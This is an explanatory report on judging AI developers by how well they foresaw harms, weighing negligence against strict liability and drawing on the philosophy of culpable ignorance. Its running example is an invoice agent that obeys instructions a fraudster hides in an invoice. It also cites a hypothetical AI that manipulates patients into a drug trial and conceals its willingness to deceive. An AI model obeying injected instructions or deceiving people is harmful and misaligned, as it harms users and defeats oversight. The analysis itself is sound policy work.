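# Holding AI developers accountable for the quality of their foresight

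## What does it mean to hold a developer accountable for foresight?

Holding AI developers accountable for foresight means making them answer for how well they anticipated the harm their systems might do, whether or not harm followed. Courts, customers and journalists mostly judge developers by what went wrong, while regulators and auditors mostly look at precautions such as tests, filters and access limits. Judging foresight means looking at an earlier stage and asking how well the developer worked out what it needed to take precautions against.

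The idea applies most to companies that train general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and similar products, which other firms adapt. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, in which participants see the group's answers between rounds. For nearly all of 24 risks, the experts' median rating put these developers between "highly" and "primarily" responsible. One participant explained that developers decide a model's design, structure and critical parameters. The experts rated governance bodies about as responsible. These ratings are opinions about who should act, and a company that is well placed to act may still be bad at prediction.

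### The terms

This report uses the narrow definition of accountability that the public-administration scholar Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor is accountable when it has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a professional body or a journalist. The consequences can be negative, such as fines or bad publicity, or positive, such as approval or rewards. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A company that posts a risk report on its website is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a specific forum can question the report and act on the answers.

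Foresight means an organised effort to work out what may happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be, early enough to act. A list of harms without their likelihood or severity doesn't meet this definition, because it doesn't help anyone decide which to deal with first. Neither does a correct forecast that comes too late to act on.

Foreseeability, by contrast, is a legal question about whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. Because that person is hypothetical, a harm can be foreseeable even if the actual developer never considered it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that negligence may be hard to prove against the developer of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending messages or making purchases), because agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. The paper also notes that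 developers speak confidently about the benefits their agents will bring, and that it would be dangerous to believe them about the benefits while accepting their lawyers' argument that nobody can predict the harms.

### Harm, precautions and anticipation

A developer can be held accountable for the harm it caused, for the precautions it took, or for how well it anticipated the harm. These standards can lead to very different verdicts, as an invented example shows.

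Developer A builds an agent that reads a small firm's email and pays its invoices. Before release, A's staff spend several weeks attacking it and find that it sometimes obeys instructions a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. They cap the size of payments and require a person to confirm every new payee. They then write down a 2% chance that, with these measures in place, some customer will lose a substantial sum this way in the first year. Eight months later, a customer loses a substantial sum this way. Developer B sells a similar agent, but nobody at B asked what could go wrong or wrote anything down. Suppose the true chance of the same loss at B is 10%, but the year passes without one.

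If harm were the only test, A would be held accountable and B would not. Over many cases, harm is more common among careless developers. On average, one in fifty developers like A would suffer the loss each year, compared with five in fifty like B. But harm is a poor guide to carelessness in any single case, because about forty-five of the fifty careless developers would get through the year without a loss.

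An inspector who checked precautions would do better, because A's cap and confirmation rule are a sensible response to a known weakness and B has no such response. But suppose B had copied the same two rules from an industry template without knowing what they were for, and its risk had also fallen to 2%. The inspector would then find no difference between the companies, even though only A knows what the rules guard against and can notice when a new version of the agent or a new group of customers makes them inadequate.

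A does well on anticipation and B fails, even though B hurt nobody. A looked for possible harms, identified this one and estimated its probability in advance. The loss does not refute the estimate, since a 2% event should happen one time in fifty. But a forum could fault A's forecast, even in a year without losses, if the hidden instructions had kept getting past both safeguards in testing and the staff had written 2% anyway.

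Good foresight also does not excuse what a company does next. A developer that estimated a 30% chance of fraud and released the agent with no safeguards would have anticipated the risk well but behaved worse than B. Moral philosophers call this recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. B was negligent, because it was unaware of a risk it should have known about.

The Computing Community Consortium's *Addressing Harms* (2024), a statement by a task force of computing researchers, calls the harmful effects in cases like B's "willfully unforeseen". The task force argues that many harms are of this kind because companies reward staff for writing code and for narrow, local benefits, and give them little reason to think about what could go wrong. Developers remain responsible for the impacts they should have foreseen, even if they did not foresee them.

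*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes a stricter view. It concerns harms, such as dependency or a weakening grip on reality, that build up slowly as people come to rely on AI assistants and that only monitoring across many users would reveal. The paper compares the developer to a fiduciary, a person such as a trustee who must act in someone else's interest, and argues that the developer therefore has a duty to know about such harms. A developer that could detect a growing pattern of harm but doesn't is in breach, even if nothing could have prevented the harm. The duty requires only reasonable inquiry, and a design that protects users' privacy may legitimately keep the developer from seeing some things. But a developer evades the duty if it chooses a design so that it cannot know. The argument depends on the reliance that developers have cultivated in their users, and it deals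 more with monitoring a product in use than with forecasting before release. Still, it treats failing to look as wrong in itself, and the case against a lucky B rests on that claim.

Luck also complicates accountability. The philosophers van de Poel and Sand observe that some risks are unknowable until they occur, and most people assume that nobody can be responsible for what they cannot control. Judging developers on their anticipation partly answers this worry, since A and B both controlled whether they looked, even though neither controlled whether a fraudster struck that year. But a developer may search competently and still miss something that no search would have found. A fair forum would then have to give the developer credit for searching and not blame it for what it missed.

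### Looking ahead and looking back

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "What is a person responsible for?" can be two different questions. Asked after an accident, it is about backward-looking responsibility, or fault, and the answer leads to blame or punishment. Asked on an ordinary day, it is about forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to make sure that something happens or does not happen, such as a parent's duty to care for a child. Blame for an outcome normally requires that the person helped to cause it, but a duty to prevent an outcome can fall on someone who would not have caused it, simply because that person is able to help and well placed to do so.

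Accountability for foresight combines forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. A developer has a duty to find out what its system may do, and is later judged on how well it carried out that duty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) connects the two, but for the people who supervise AI agents rather than the firms that build them. It describes forward-looking responsibility as the obligations that come with a role, and anticipating what an agent may do is part of the supervisor's role. A supervisor who anticipates is therefore already fulfilling a responsibility, and if harm occurs later, the scope of her blame depends on what she had a duty to do beforehand. Extending this argument to developers requires a further premise, that anticipating harm is part of their role too. The paper does not supply that premise; the duty it names for providers is to ship a system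 that a person can oversee.

Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, with actors accounting for their conduct afterwards, although he adds that the practice also serves prevention. For foresight, the relevant conduct is the act of anticipating, so a forum need not wait for any harm. On the day of release, a regulator could question A about its 2% estimate and ask B why it had none. The regulator might ask how A reached its estimate (process accountability) or check over the years how A's estimates turn out (outcome accountability).

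### Where the idea comes from

The oldest strand of this debate is a problem that the technology-policy scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to control, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, control has become expensive and slow. If this Collingridge dilemma held strictly, grading anyone on early foresight would be pointless.

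Genus and Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's remedies mostly work around ignorance by making decisions easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, and choosing technologies that tolerate error. He left some room for prediction, since knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid a big mistake even when nobody yet knows how the particular technology will behave in use. But his main test is whether people can reverse a choice, and a developer that could withdraw its product could pass without forecasting anything. Withdrawal is not always possible, because a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies, and any problems it failed to foresee stay in circulation.

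Anticipatory governance, an approach that developed around nanotechnology in the United States, starts from the same worry about timing. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a broad, society-wide capacity to manage emerging technologies while they can still be managed. It combines foresight with public engagement and with "integration", which encourages scientists and engineers to reflect on their roles as they work. In *Steering AI's Future*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) apply a version of the approach to AI for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Foresight comes under strategic intelligence, along with tools such as a monitor of AI incidents. The approach is mainly meant for governments, and a country could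 be very good at it and still be unable to tell whether A forecast better than B.

Responsible innovation comes closer to the individual innovator. Its advocates, whose ideas the European Union took into its research funding, ask that innovation have four qualities:

- anticipation, which means exploring possible effects, intended and unintended;
- deliberation, or inclusion, which brings in the views of the public and of affected groups;
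- reflection on purposes, motives and likely impacts;
- responsiveness, the readiness to change course in the light of the other three.

Advocates of anticipation say explicitly that it means exploring possibilities, not making predictions. This position is modest and defensible, but it leaves little to check afterwards, because a team that explored twenty futures has made no claim that could turn out wrong. Genus and Stirling complain that most of this literature neglects the quality of accountability, and note that some writers in the field reject accountability outright as "traumatic" and "infantilising" for innovators.

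In *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) study how experts with influence over AI think about distributing forward-looking responsibility for safety and democracy. They had argued earlier that AI experts bear more of this responsibility than other people because they have the ability and the position to steer the technology. Their example was a social media algorithm that recommends posts, which the programmer intends to keep users on the site. Users then see more and more of what they already agree with, and public debate suffers, even though the algorithm works as designed. Hedlund and Persson think experts should make a reasonable effort to foresee such effects, beyond what the law or an employer requires, and that ignorance is a weak excuse for anyone who could have acquired the knowledge. Since one programmer may see only part of the system,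 they would expect this foresight from the profession as a whole.

They leave open what counts as a reasonable effort. They also do not solve the problem that laypeople have no good way to check an expert's claim that she could not have foreseen an effect, and must more or less take her word for it.

The phrase closest to this subject is "anticipatory accountability", which appears in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), an Alan Turing Institute guide for the British public sector. It covers decisions during design and development, while "remedial accountability" covers putting things right after deployment. Leslie wants teams to give priority to the anticipatory kind. He also asks for answerability, which means a human can justify each step, and auditability, which requires records that let outsiders check how soundly and diligently the team worked. Any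 scheme for judging foresight would need both. But in Leslie's usage the team anticipates the project's accountability needs, so auditors could find its records complete and its staff answerable without assessing the quality of its expectations about harm.

### What a scheme would have to settle

To turn the idea into a test, its designers would have to decide what developers should foresee, how far ahead and by what method, and who should judge their foresight.

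The "what" is partly a matter of how specific a prediction should be. "Someone may misuse this agent" covers nearly every misuse but is too vague to be useful, whereas A named the loss, the victim and the route. It is also a matter of how many steps of consequences to follow. The Computing Community Consortium task force notes that engineers can usually estimate the direct effects of a faster processor, but that self-driving cars that use less energy per mile could still raise total emissions if people travel more.

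The time horizon matters because one-year and ten-year forecasts need different evidence. A's figure covered twelve months and one kind of fraud. The damage recommendation algorithms may do to public debate builds up through the behaviour of millions of users, so a duty to forecast only the first year would leave most of it out. A duty to forecast much further ahead would require developers to predict how other people will adapt, which is far harder than predicting what an agent does with an invoice.

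A developer's method matters more in judging its foresight than in judging harm, because on the day of release there are no results to compare with the forecast. One method is to attack one's own system, as A did. Another is to talk to the people the system will affect. The Computing Community Consortium task force observes that these communities often easily see what the builders miss, so a company that consulted only its own engineers might have searched carefully and still missed problems.

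Whoever judges the developer has to be able to tell "we could not have known" from "we did not look", which takes both expertise and access to the records. A journalist doesn't have A's test logs and usually lacks the training to read them. A rival company has the training and an interest in finding fault. A regulator would need staff who could repeat the attack on the invoice reader and judge whether 2% was a sensible conclusion to draw from it.

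## Why not wait for harm and then make the developer pay?

Waiting for harm is simpler than judging a developer's forecast at release. If an AI invoice agent loses a customer's money, the customer sues and the developer pays. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to anticipate it, and nobody outside the company has to judge how well it does so.

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, has two main standards for deciding when a developer must pay. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. Under strict liability, it pays no matter how careful it was. Only negligence clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, according to Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

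### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where those responsible pay for any damage even if they took every precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that negligence is too narrow. When a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court considers whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. If a company did all the usual testing and a criminal still got past the model's safeguards and used it to run a huge scam, the company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

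Strict liability would remove that escape. It would also make developers use what they know about the abilities and weaknesses of their own systems, which is far more than any regulator knows. Under Weil's proposal, they would pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they followed best practice. If the best available safeguards still leave too much risk, a company that expects to pay will hold the model back until the safeguards improve.

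Suppose the fraud in the invoice-agent example would cost $5 million. Under strict liability, B's 10% chance of causing it gives B an expected liability of $500,000 a year, and A's 2% chance gives A one of $100,000. B could cut its expected liability by $400,000 a year by doing what A did, and no judge would have to ask what B's staff had thought about fraud. But B has never looked for the risk, so it doesn't know it faces this liability. Strict liability gives a company a reason to investigate a danger it already suspects, and an insurer might make it investigate others, but a company with neither suspicions nor an insurer may learn of a danger only from its first loss.

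Henson, another advocate of strict liability, argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that victims should not have to prove negligence, because the creators of AI admit that they don't know what their technology can do. On this view, poor foresight is a reason to make the whole industry pay, and nobody has to judge each company's foresight separately. Judges may be bad at that anyway. Kevin Frazier, writing in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they don't intend. He sees this as a reason not to rely on tort law at all for now, but the worry is greatest under negligence, where a court has to decide what a careful developer would have done.

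### Why liability can discourage investigation

Ramakrishnan objects that making developers pay after harm occurs discourages them from testing for dangers. When a developer tests for a danger and finds it, a plaintiff's lawyer can later use the record as evidence that the product causes this kind of harm and that the company knew. Showing that the company knew opens the way to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. The company may answer that its testing proves reasonable care, but it cannot tell in advance which argument will win, and a company that never ran the test has no record to hand over. Bad findings already hurt a company's reputation, and the prospect of lawsuits gives it one more reason not to look. Lawyers know this pattern well from cases about toxic substances.

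In other industries, regulators counteract this pressure. American agencies can order tests of chemicals and recalls of cars, for example. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI, although he notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols and report incidents. Outsiders cannot easily investigate the risks, because a handful of companies have most of the expertise and the most advanced systems. Independent testing groups depend on those companies for access, and many of their staff used to work there. Some of the worst possibilities, such as systems that evade human control or help people make biological weapons, are also among the least understood. Society therefore relies on developers to discover the risks.

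Liability thus gives companies less reason to investigate, even though everyone else depends on their investigations. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He argues from incentives and from experience with other products, and does not measure whether any AI company has tested less for fear of lawsuits.

The first court cases suggest that the threat of liability could lead developers to test more, so that they have results to cite in their defence, but could equally lead them to write less down. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and cites the safety scorecard it publishes.

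The two liability rules discourage different kinds of knowledge, and negligence does more to discourage evidence of fault. Under negligence, the company pays only if it behaved carelessly, so a memo showing that staff knew of a danger and released the model anyway can lose the company the case. Under strict liability, the plaintiff can win without the memo, but it still increases what the company pays, because punitive damages and juries' awards for pain and suffering grow with the company's guilt. Strict liability therefore only partly removes the incentive to avoid such evidence. Abolishing those awards would remove the rest, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would do too much harm, since ordinary compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to be careful.

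Strict liability discourages companies from producing evidence of causation more than negligence does. Victims no longer have to prove carelessness, so they need little more than proof that the product caused their injury, and a study that supplies this proof costs the company more. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used it in an attack, whereas if it publishes the weights, victims will struggle to prove which model the hacker used. Both liability rules therefore give the developer a reason to publish, which is the more dangerous kind of release. Under negligence, however, the developer must also consider that a jury may find that choice careless, a risk it doesn't face under strict liability.

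How much this matters depends on how easily victims can trace the harm. A bank statement shows that the invoice agent paid a fraudster, so ignorance won't protect B from a claim, and strict liability should work fairly well. For a harm such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, the developer's own research may be the only convincing proof that the product caused it. In such cases, strict liability gives the developer a strong reason not to do the research.

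### When the damage is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a powerful model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in property damage. The other carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage but would be considerably more profitable if nothing went wrong. The expected damage to society is $10 billion in the safer case and $50 billion in the riskier one. If the company is worth $800 billion, its expected loss under strict liability is $8 billion in both cases, because either accident would take everything it has. It therefore has no financial reason to give up the extra profit by choosing the safer release.

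Negligence works better here, because the company may owe nothing if a jury agrees that it took reasonable care. Suppose the safer release improves its chance of winning such a case by ten percentage points. Before release, that is worth about $800 million to the company (1% × 10% × $800 billion), enough to outweigh a modest difference in profit. Negligence also gives the company's lawyers a reason to tell its managers that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin.

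Ramakrishnan also gives the example of a company worth $5 billion whose product might cause $200 billion in damage. The company can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected damage to society | Company's expected loss if it must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
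| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, because it costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents $1.8 billion in expected damage. But under strict liability, the company's total cost is lowest with the basic programme, at $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

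Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes. The incentive is strong enough for the advanced programme. If courts accept that programme as reasonable care, the company spends $50 million and owes nothing, which is less than the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million. But if courts demand the comprehensive programme, the company must spend $200 million to be safe from lawsuits, so it will stay with the basic one. The company has only $5 billion to lose, and no rule about who pays afterwards can change that. Ramakrishnan says that the problem remains severe under negligence.

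The limit weakens a company's incentive to forecast harm as well as its incentive to take precautions. Under strict liability, a company that would not survive $1 trillion in damages gains nothing financially by learning that the true figure is $5 trillion, even though other people most need forecasts of harms that large.

Between a disaster and the verdict, a developer may be tempted into what economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects that in two years a court will order it to pay $80 billion. If it carries on prudently, its owners will end up with nothing. It could instead rush out a new model that has a 20% chance of earning $100 billion and an 80% chance of wiping out what is left of the company. On average this loses $20 billion, without counting any harm to the public. But the owners keep $70 billion if the gamble succeeds and are no worse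 off if it fails, so for them it is a good bet. Ramakrishnan fears that a frontier developer in financial distress would race even faster towards superhuman AI. A negligence rule reduces the temptation somewhat, because the company might win the first case and new recklessness could turn the jury against it. The prospect of a government bailout would not remove the temptation, since directors could still expect to lose money and their positions.

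### What remains in dispute

Weil recognises the insolvency problem too. He writes that a company whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt, so it would have no financial reason to prevent further deaths. He would let courts award punitive damages after near misses, which AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, describes as "nearly catastrophic" disasters. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, fails to recruit enough people honestly and manipulates patients into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would make the company pay for the patients' injuries and also for the larger risk it took, because a more cunning system might have hidden its willingness to deceive until it could do far more damage.

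Whether this works depends on how often near misses happen. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable loss. If the largest insurable loss were $10 billion, they could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they could cover $100 billion. Nobody knows the real ratio. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil accepts that regulators may have to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

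Near-miss damages would also require a court to estimate how large a catastrophe the developer had risked, a task that strict liability seemed to avoid. Weil asks safety researchers to develop methods for this. The court would need much the same expertise and records as a regulator judging the developer's forecast. Much of the evidence would come from the developer's own files, where an honest memo about how badly things could go might add billions to the award. The disincentive to investigate that Ramakrishnan describes would then grow, unless the law also penalised companies for failing to investigate, a remedy he suggests to legislatures.

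Under ordinary strict liability, a court must still decide whether a risk was foreseeable, though at a more general level. Weil expects courts to ask whether developing advanced AI creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk" even when developers take reasonable care. A court could answer this once for the whole activity, which is easier than examining each company's forecasts.

The two scholars also disagree about the limits of negligence law. Weil argues that it cannot hold a company liable for releasing a system whose behaviour nobody could predict if the company took every known precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a system can itself be negligent, just as courts have held that a drug company may be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He looked for a case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour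 was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

Weil also objects that a plaintiff who shows that a developer tested too little must still show that more testing would have prevented the injury. That may be very hard with a system nobody fully understands, so companies like B, which never looked for the risk, could be the hardest to sue for failing to test. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax this requirement when the defendant's carelessness increased the chance of exactly the kind of accident that happened. His precedents involve drugs, asbestos and missing warnings, and it is uncertain how far judges will extend them to AI.

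Finally, Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would keep useful systems off the market, because developers would pay for all the harm while much of the benefit went to other people. For example, a freely published model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it may help defenders more, and the defenders don't pay for it. Weil replies that if the benefits outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost through higher prices, but this reply holds only for benefits the developer can charge for.

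Weil and Ramakrishnan both accept that liability cannot handle the largest risks alone. Weil would still make it the main tool, because he thinks no regulator could write rules that ensure safety, short of banning the most capable models. Ramakrishnan used to be closer to this position, and wrote in the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law should govern AI. He now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging and wants the law to require developers to investigate the risks. Independent parties would check, before any harm occurs, that developers do this diligently and competently. Weil's doubt about regulators applies less to this proposal, because a regulator can require a serious search for dangers without knowing how to make the system safe.

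### Culpable ignorance

There is also a moral argument for judging the search itself. Suppose B's agent loses a customer's money, and B's managers say truthfully that they didn't know a fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice. Whether this excuses them depends on why they didn't know.

The philosopher Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, gives the example of Ed, who unknowingly strays onto private land while walking through the woods. Ed is to blame for his ignorance, and therefore for trespassing, if the owner had marked the boundary clearly and he paid no attention, but not if he watched for signs and missed them. He could have checked the property records at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence doesn't require that of a walker. In Rosen's view, ignorance excuses people unless it comes from a failure to do what morality requires of people in their position.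 Whether B's managers are to blame therefore depends on what they had a duty to investigate and whether they did.

Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, asks whether a person who fails to inquire, and later does harm without realising it, is to blame for the harm as well as for the earlier failure. Philosophers use her term "benighting act" for that earlier failure, such as throwing away a safety manual unread. The three traditional answers are that culpable ignorance is no excuse, a partial excuse, or a full excuse, so that all the blame belongs to the benighting act. In 1983 Smith concluded that only an appeal to moral luck could support the two stricter answers. She now believes that even this appeal does not fully support them and that no argument in their favour is available. If she is right, B's managers are to blame for not looking, and the customer's loss adds nothing to their guilt.

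But B's managers may not have known that they ought to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a regress argument that Rosen and others build from this possibility. If the managers didn't realise that skipping the search was wrong, they are to blame for skipping it only if they are to blame for that ignorance. Perhaps the ignorance came from an earlier decision not to hire a security engineer. If they didn't realise that decision was wrong either, the same question arises about their earlier ignorance. The regress ends only with what philosophers call an akratic act, in which someone makes a choice knowing that it is wrong, all things considered.

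Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy, who defend versions of the argument, infer that blame for ignorant wrongdoing is rarely deserved. Rosen concludes that people can seldom know whether it is deserved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that he thinks it very hard to tell someone who acts against his own firm judgement from someone who talks himself out of that judgement first. *Clifford's Sea Captain* (2017) quotes the opening of a story by the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford about a shipowner who seems to be of the second kind. He suspects that his old ship is unfit to carry emigrants and considers an expensive overhaul. Then he reminds himself how many storms she has survived, until he sincerely believes she is safe. Clifford holds him responsible for that belief because he reached it by stifling his doubts.

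Most philosophers think the regress argument excuses too many people, but they disagree about where it fails. Some say a person need only be aware of a risk of doing wrong to be blameworthy, as the shipowner plainly was. FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, says ignorance can be culpable when it comes from vices such as laziness, overconfidence or lack of curiosity, even if the person never recognised them as vices. Levy objects that we cannot reasonably expect people to correct faults they cannot see in themselves. Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, finds a tension that also affects the law. He argues that if blameless ignorance is an excuse, it is hard to blame people for whatever they could reasonably have foreseen, and that blame should require that they actually foresaw it.

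A published duty to investigate would avoid much of this difficulty. If a regulator tells developers before release which kinds of harm they must search for, B's managers can hardly say that nobody realised they should look. Either they knowingly skipped the search or they failed to read their industry's rules, so they soon run out of excuses. The duty has to be a duty to investigate, because managers can't simply decide to know what an investigation would find.

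### Moral luck

The customer's loss raises a further problem, which philosophers call moral luck. People commonly assume that responsibility requires control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, but most people also violate it. Suppose two drivers both forget to have their brakes checked, and the brakes fail in both cars, but only one driver has a child in the road ahead. We tend to blame that driver more, and American tort law also treats the two differently.

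Waiting for harm makes payment depend on this luck, because most companies as careless as B would get through the year and pay nothing. Clifford would judge them as harshly as the few that caused a loss. He argues that the shipowner would be just as guilty if the ship had been sound and made many safe voyages. *Moral luck vice and culpability* (2009), a reply to Smith, takes a less severe view. It holds that a reckless drunk driver who narrowly avoids an accident is just as bad a person as one who kills a pedestrian, but there is less to blame him for.

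On that milder view, a developer can owe compensation and also be judged on its foresight. What an unlucky company owes its customer depends on the loss, but its conduct is judged by how well it searched for possible harms, whether or not any occurred. Some luck still affects that judgement because, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out, people are also lucky or unlucky in the circumstances they face. A developer whose product resembles a well-studied one can anticipate harm more easily than a developer whose product is the first of its kind, and a fair forum would have to allow for the difference.

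## What does liability law already expect developers to foresee?

In a negligence suit against an AI developer, American judges and juries will probably ask what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, and they may ask this at three stages of the case. A developer that forecast poorly can therefore win if a reasonable developer would have done no better.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

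An injured person has to prove five things: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach in fact caused her injury, that the breach and the injury were connected closely enough to make liability fair (lawyers call this proximate cause), and that the injury was real. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that foreseeability bears on duty, breach and proximate cause. He imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies.

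If the family sues, a judge first decides whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage, but courts in most states still do. Abungu thinks this stage is the most dangerous for plaintiffs, because a judge who finds the harm unforeseeable can end the case before a jury hears how the developer behaved. Choi (2024) is less worried. He says in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts now define the duty so broadly that defendants rarely contest it, though he expects some judges to find no duty to distant victims of a free AI service. If Choi is right, changing the rules on duty would affect few cases.

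A jury then decides whether the developer breached its duty by taking too little care. It considers how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, and which precautions were available. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. In the invoice-agent example, the payment cap and confirmation rule prevent $400,000 a year in expected losses, so a developer that skipped them to save $50,000 was careless. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but the formula shows why a forecast matters. If the developer never estimated P, the jury will have to rely on somebody else's estimate.

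Whether someone breached their duty of care doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. In an example that Abungu borrows from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, one drunk driver hits a mailbox and another, equally drunk, kills two teenagers. The law counts them as equally negligent, though they owe very different damages.

At the proximate-cause stage, the jury compares the injury that occurred with the risk that made the conduct careless. The plaintiff may lose if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. The classic case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard caused a passenger's package to fall, the fireworks inside exploded, and a woman some distance away was hurt. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. The dissenting judge would have treated foreseeability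 as part of proximate cause, and American courts have disagreed about where it belongs ever since. Some have been generous to victims. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case in which the court found a bystander's death foreseeable after a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed the bystander as workers removed the taxi.

### How much detail must a developer have foreseen?

The result often depends on how the court describes the harm. Suppose the hospital's agent misread a date because the hospital had changed its record format the night before, and so concluded that the heart patient had already had his operation. The family would say that a patient died because an agent made a scheduling mistake, which anyone selling such an agent could foresee. The developer would say, also truthfully, that nobody could have predicted the date format, the timing or the agent's mistaken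 inference.

Courts have no formula for choosing whether to ask if a developer should have foreseen the broad class of harm or the particular injury. Under the usual rule, as Choi states it, the exact manner of injury doesn't matter if the developer should have foreseen the general nature of the harm. But Abungu finds that juries deciding proximate cause must usually consider the particular injury and the particular plaintiff. Most state courts also look closely at the facts when deciding duty, and some that claim to consider only broad classes of risk do the same in practice.

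The most useful description of a risk for judging foresight is one the developer could have acted on. "Fraudsters may hide instructions in documents that the agent reads" is specific enough to suggest a payment cap, and a developer can test for it without guessing which fraudster will try it or when. A description as broad as "an agent may cause a loss" is true of every agent, so it would make careful and careless developers equally able to foresee everything. A description that includes the font in which a fraudster hid his instructions is so narrow that it would make nothing foreseeable.

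Choi applies the usual rule to several excuses developers may offer. A company may say that it could not foresee a malicious user hijacking its system, but courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable. It has a better argument if another firm retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. Choi gives little weight to the argument that the model was an independent actor whose conduct broke the link between the developer and the harm, because the developer released a volatile system without proper controls, even if nobody could have predicted the specific harm.

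CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a fatal drug overdose cite a California law that they say stops AI companies from arguing in their defense that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously. Under such a law, a company may still argue that a reasonable developer would not have foreseen the injury.

### The duty to look

Ignorance is a poor defence for a manufacturer that could have found the danger by testing. The leading case is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), which a federal appeals court decided after the death of Clarence Borel, who had installed asbestos insulation for some thirty-three years. The manufacturers argued that they could not have known of the danger to insulation workers. The court held them to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which meant keeping up with research on their product. It also said that a manufacturer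 must test its product and do research in proportion to the dangers involved. The evidence indicated that none of the companies had tested how their insulation affected installers.

*Borel* was formally a strict-liability case about missing warnings, but the companies had to warn only of dangers they could reasonably foresee, so the court still had to decide what they should have known. For an AI developer, the most important part of the decision is that the more dangerous a product is, the more research its maker must do. A company selling an agent with access to bank accounts would have to test it more thoroughly than one selling an agent that suggests recipes.

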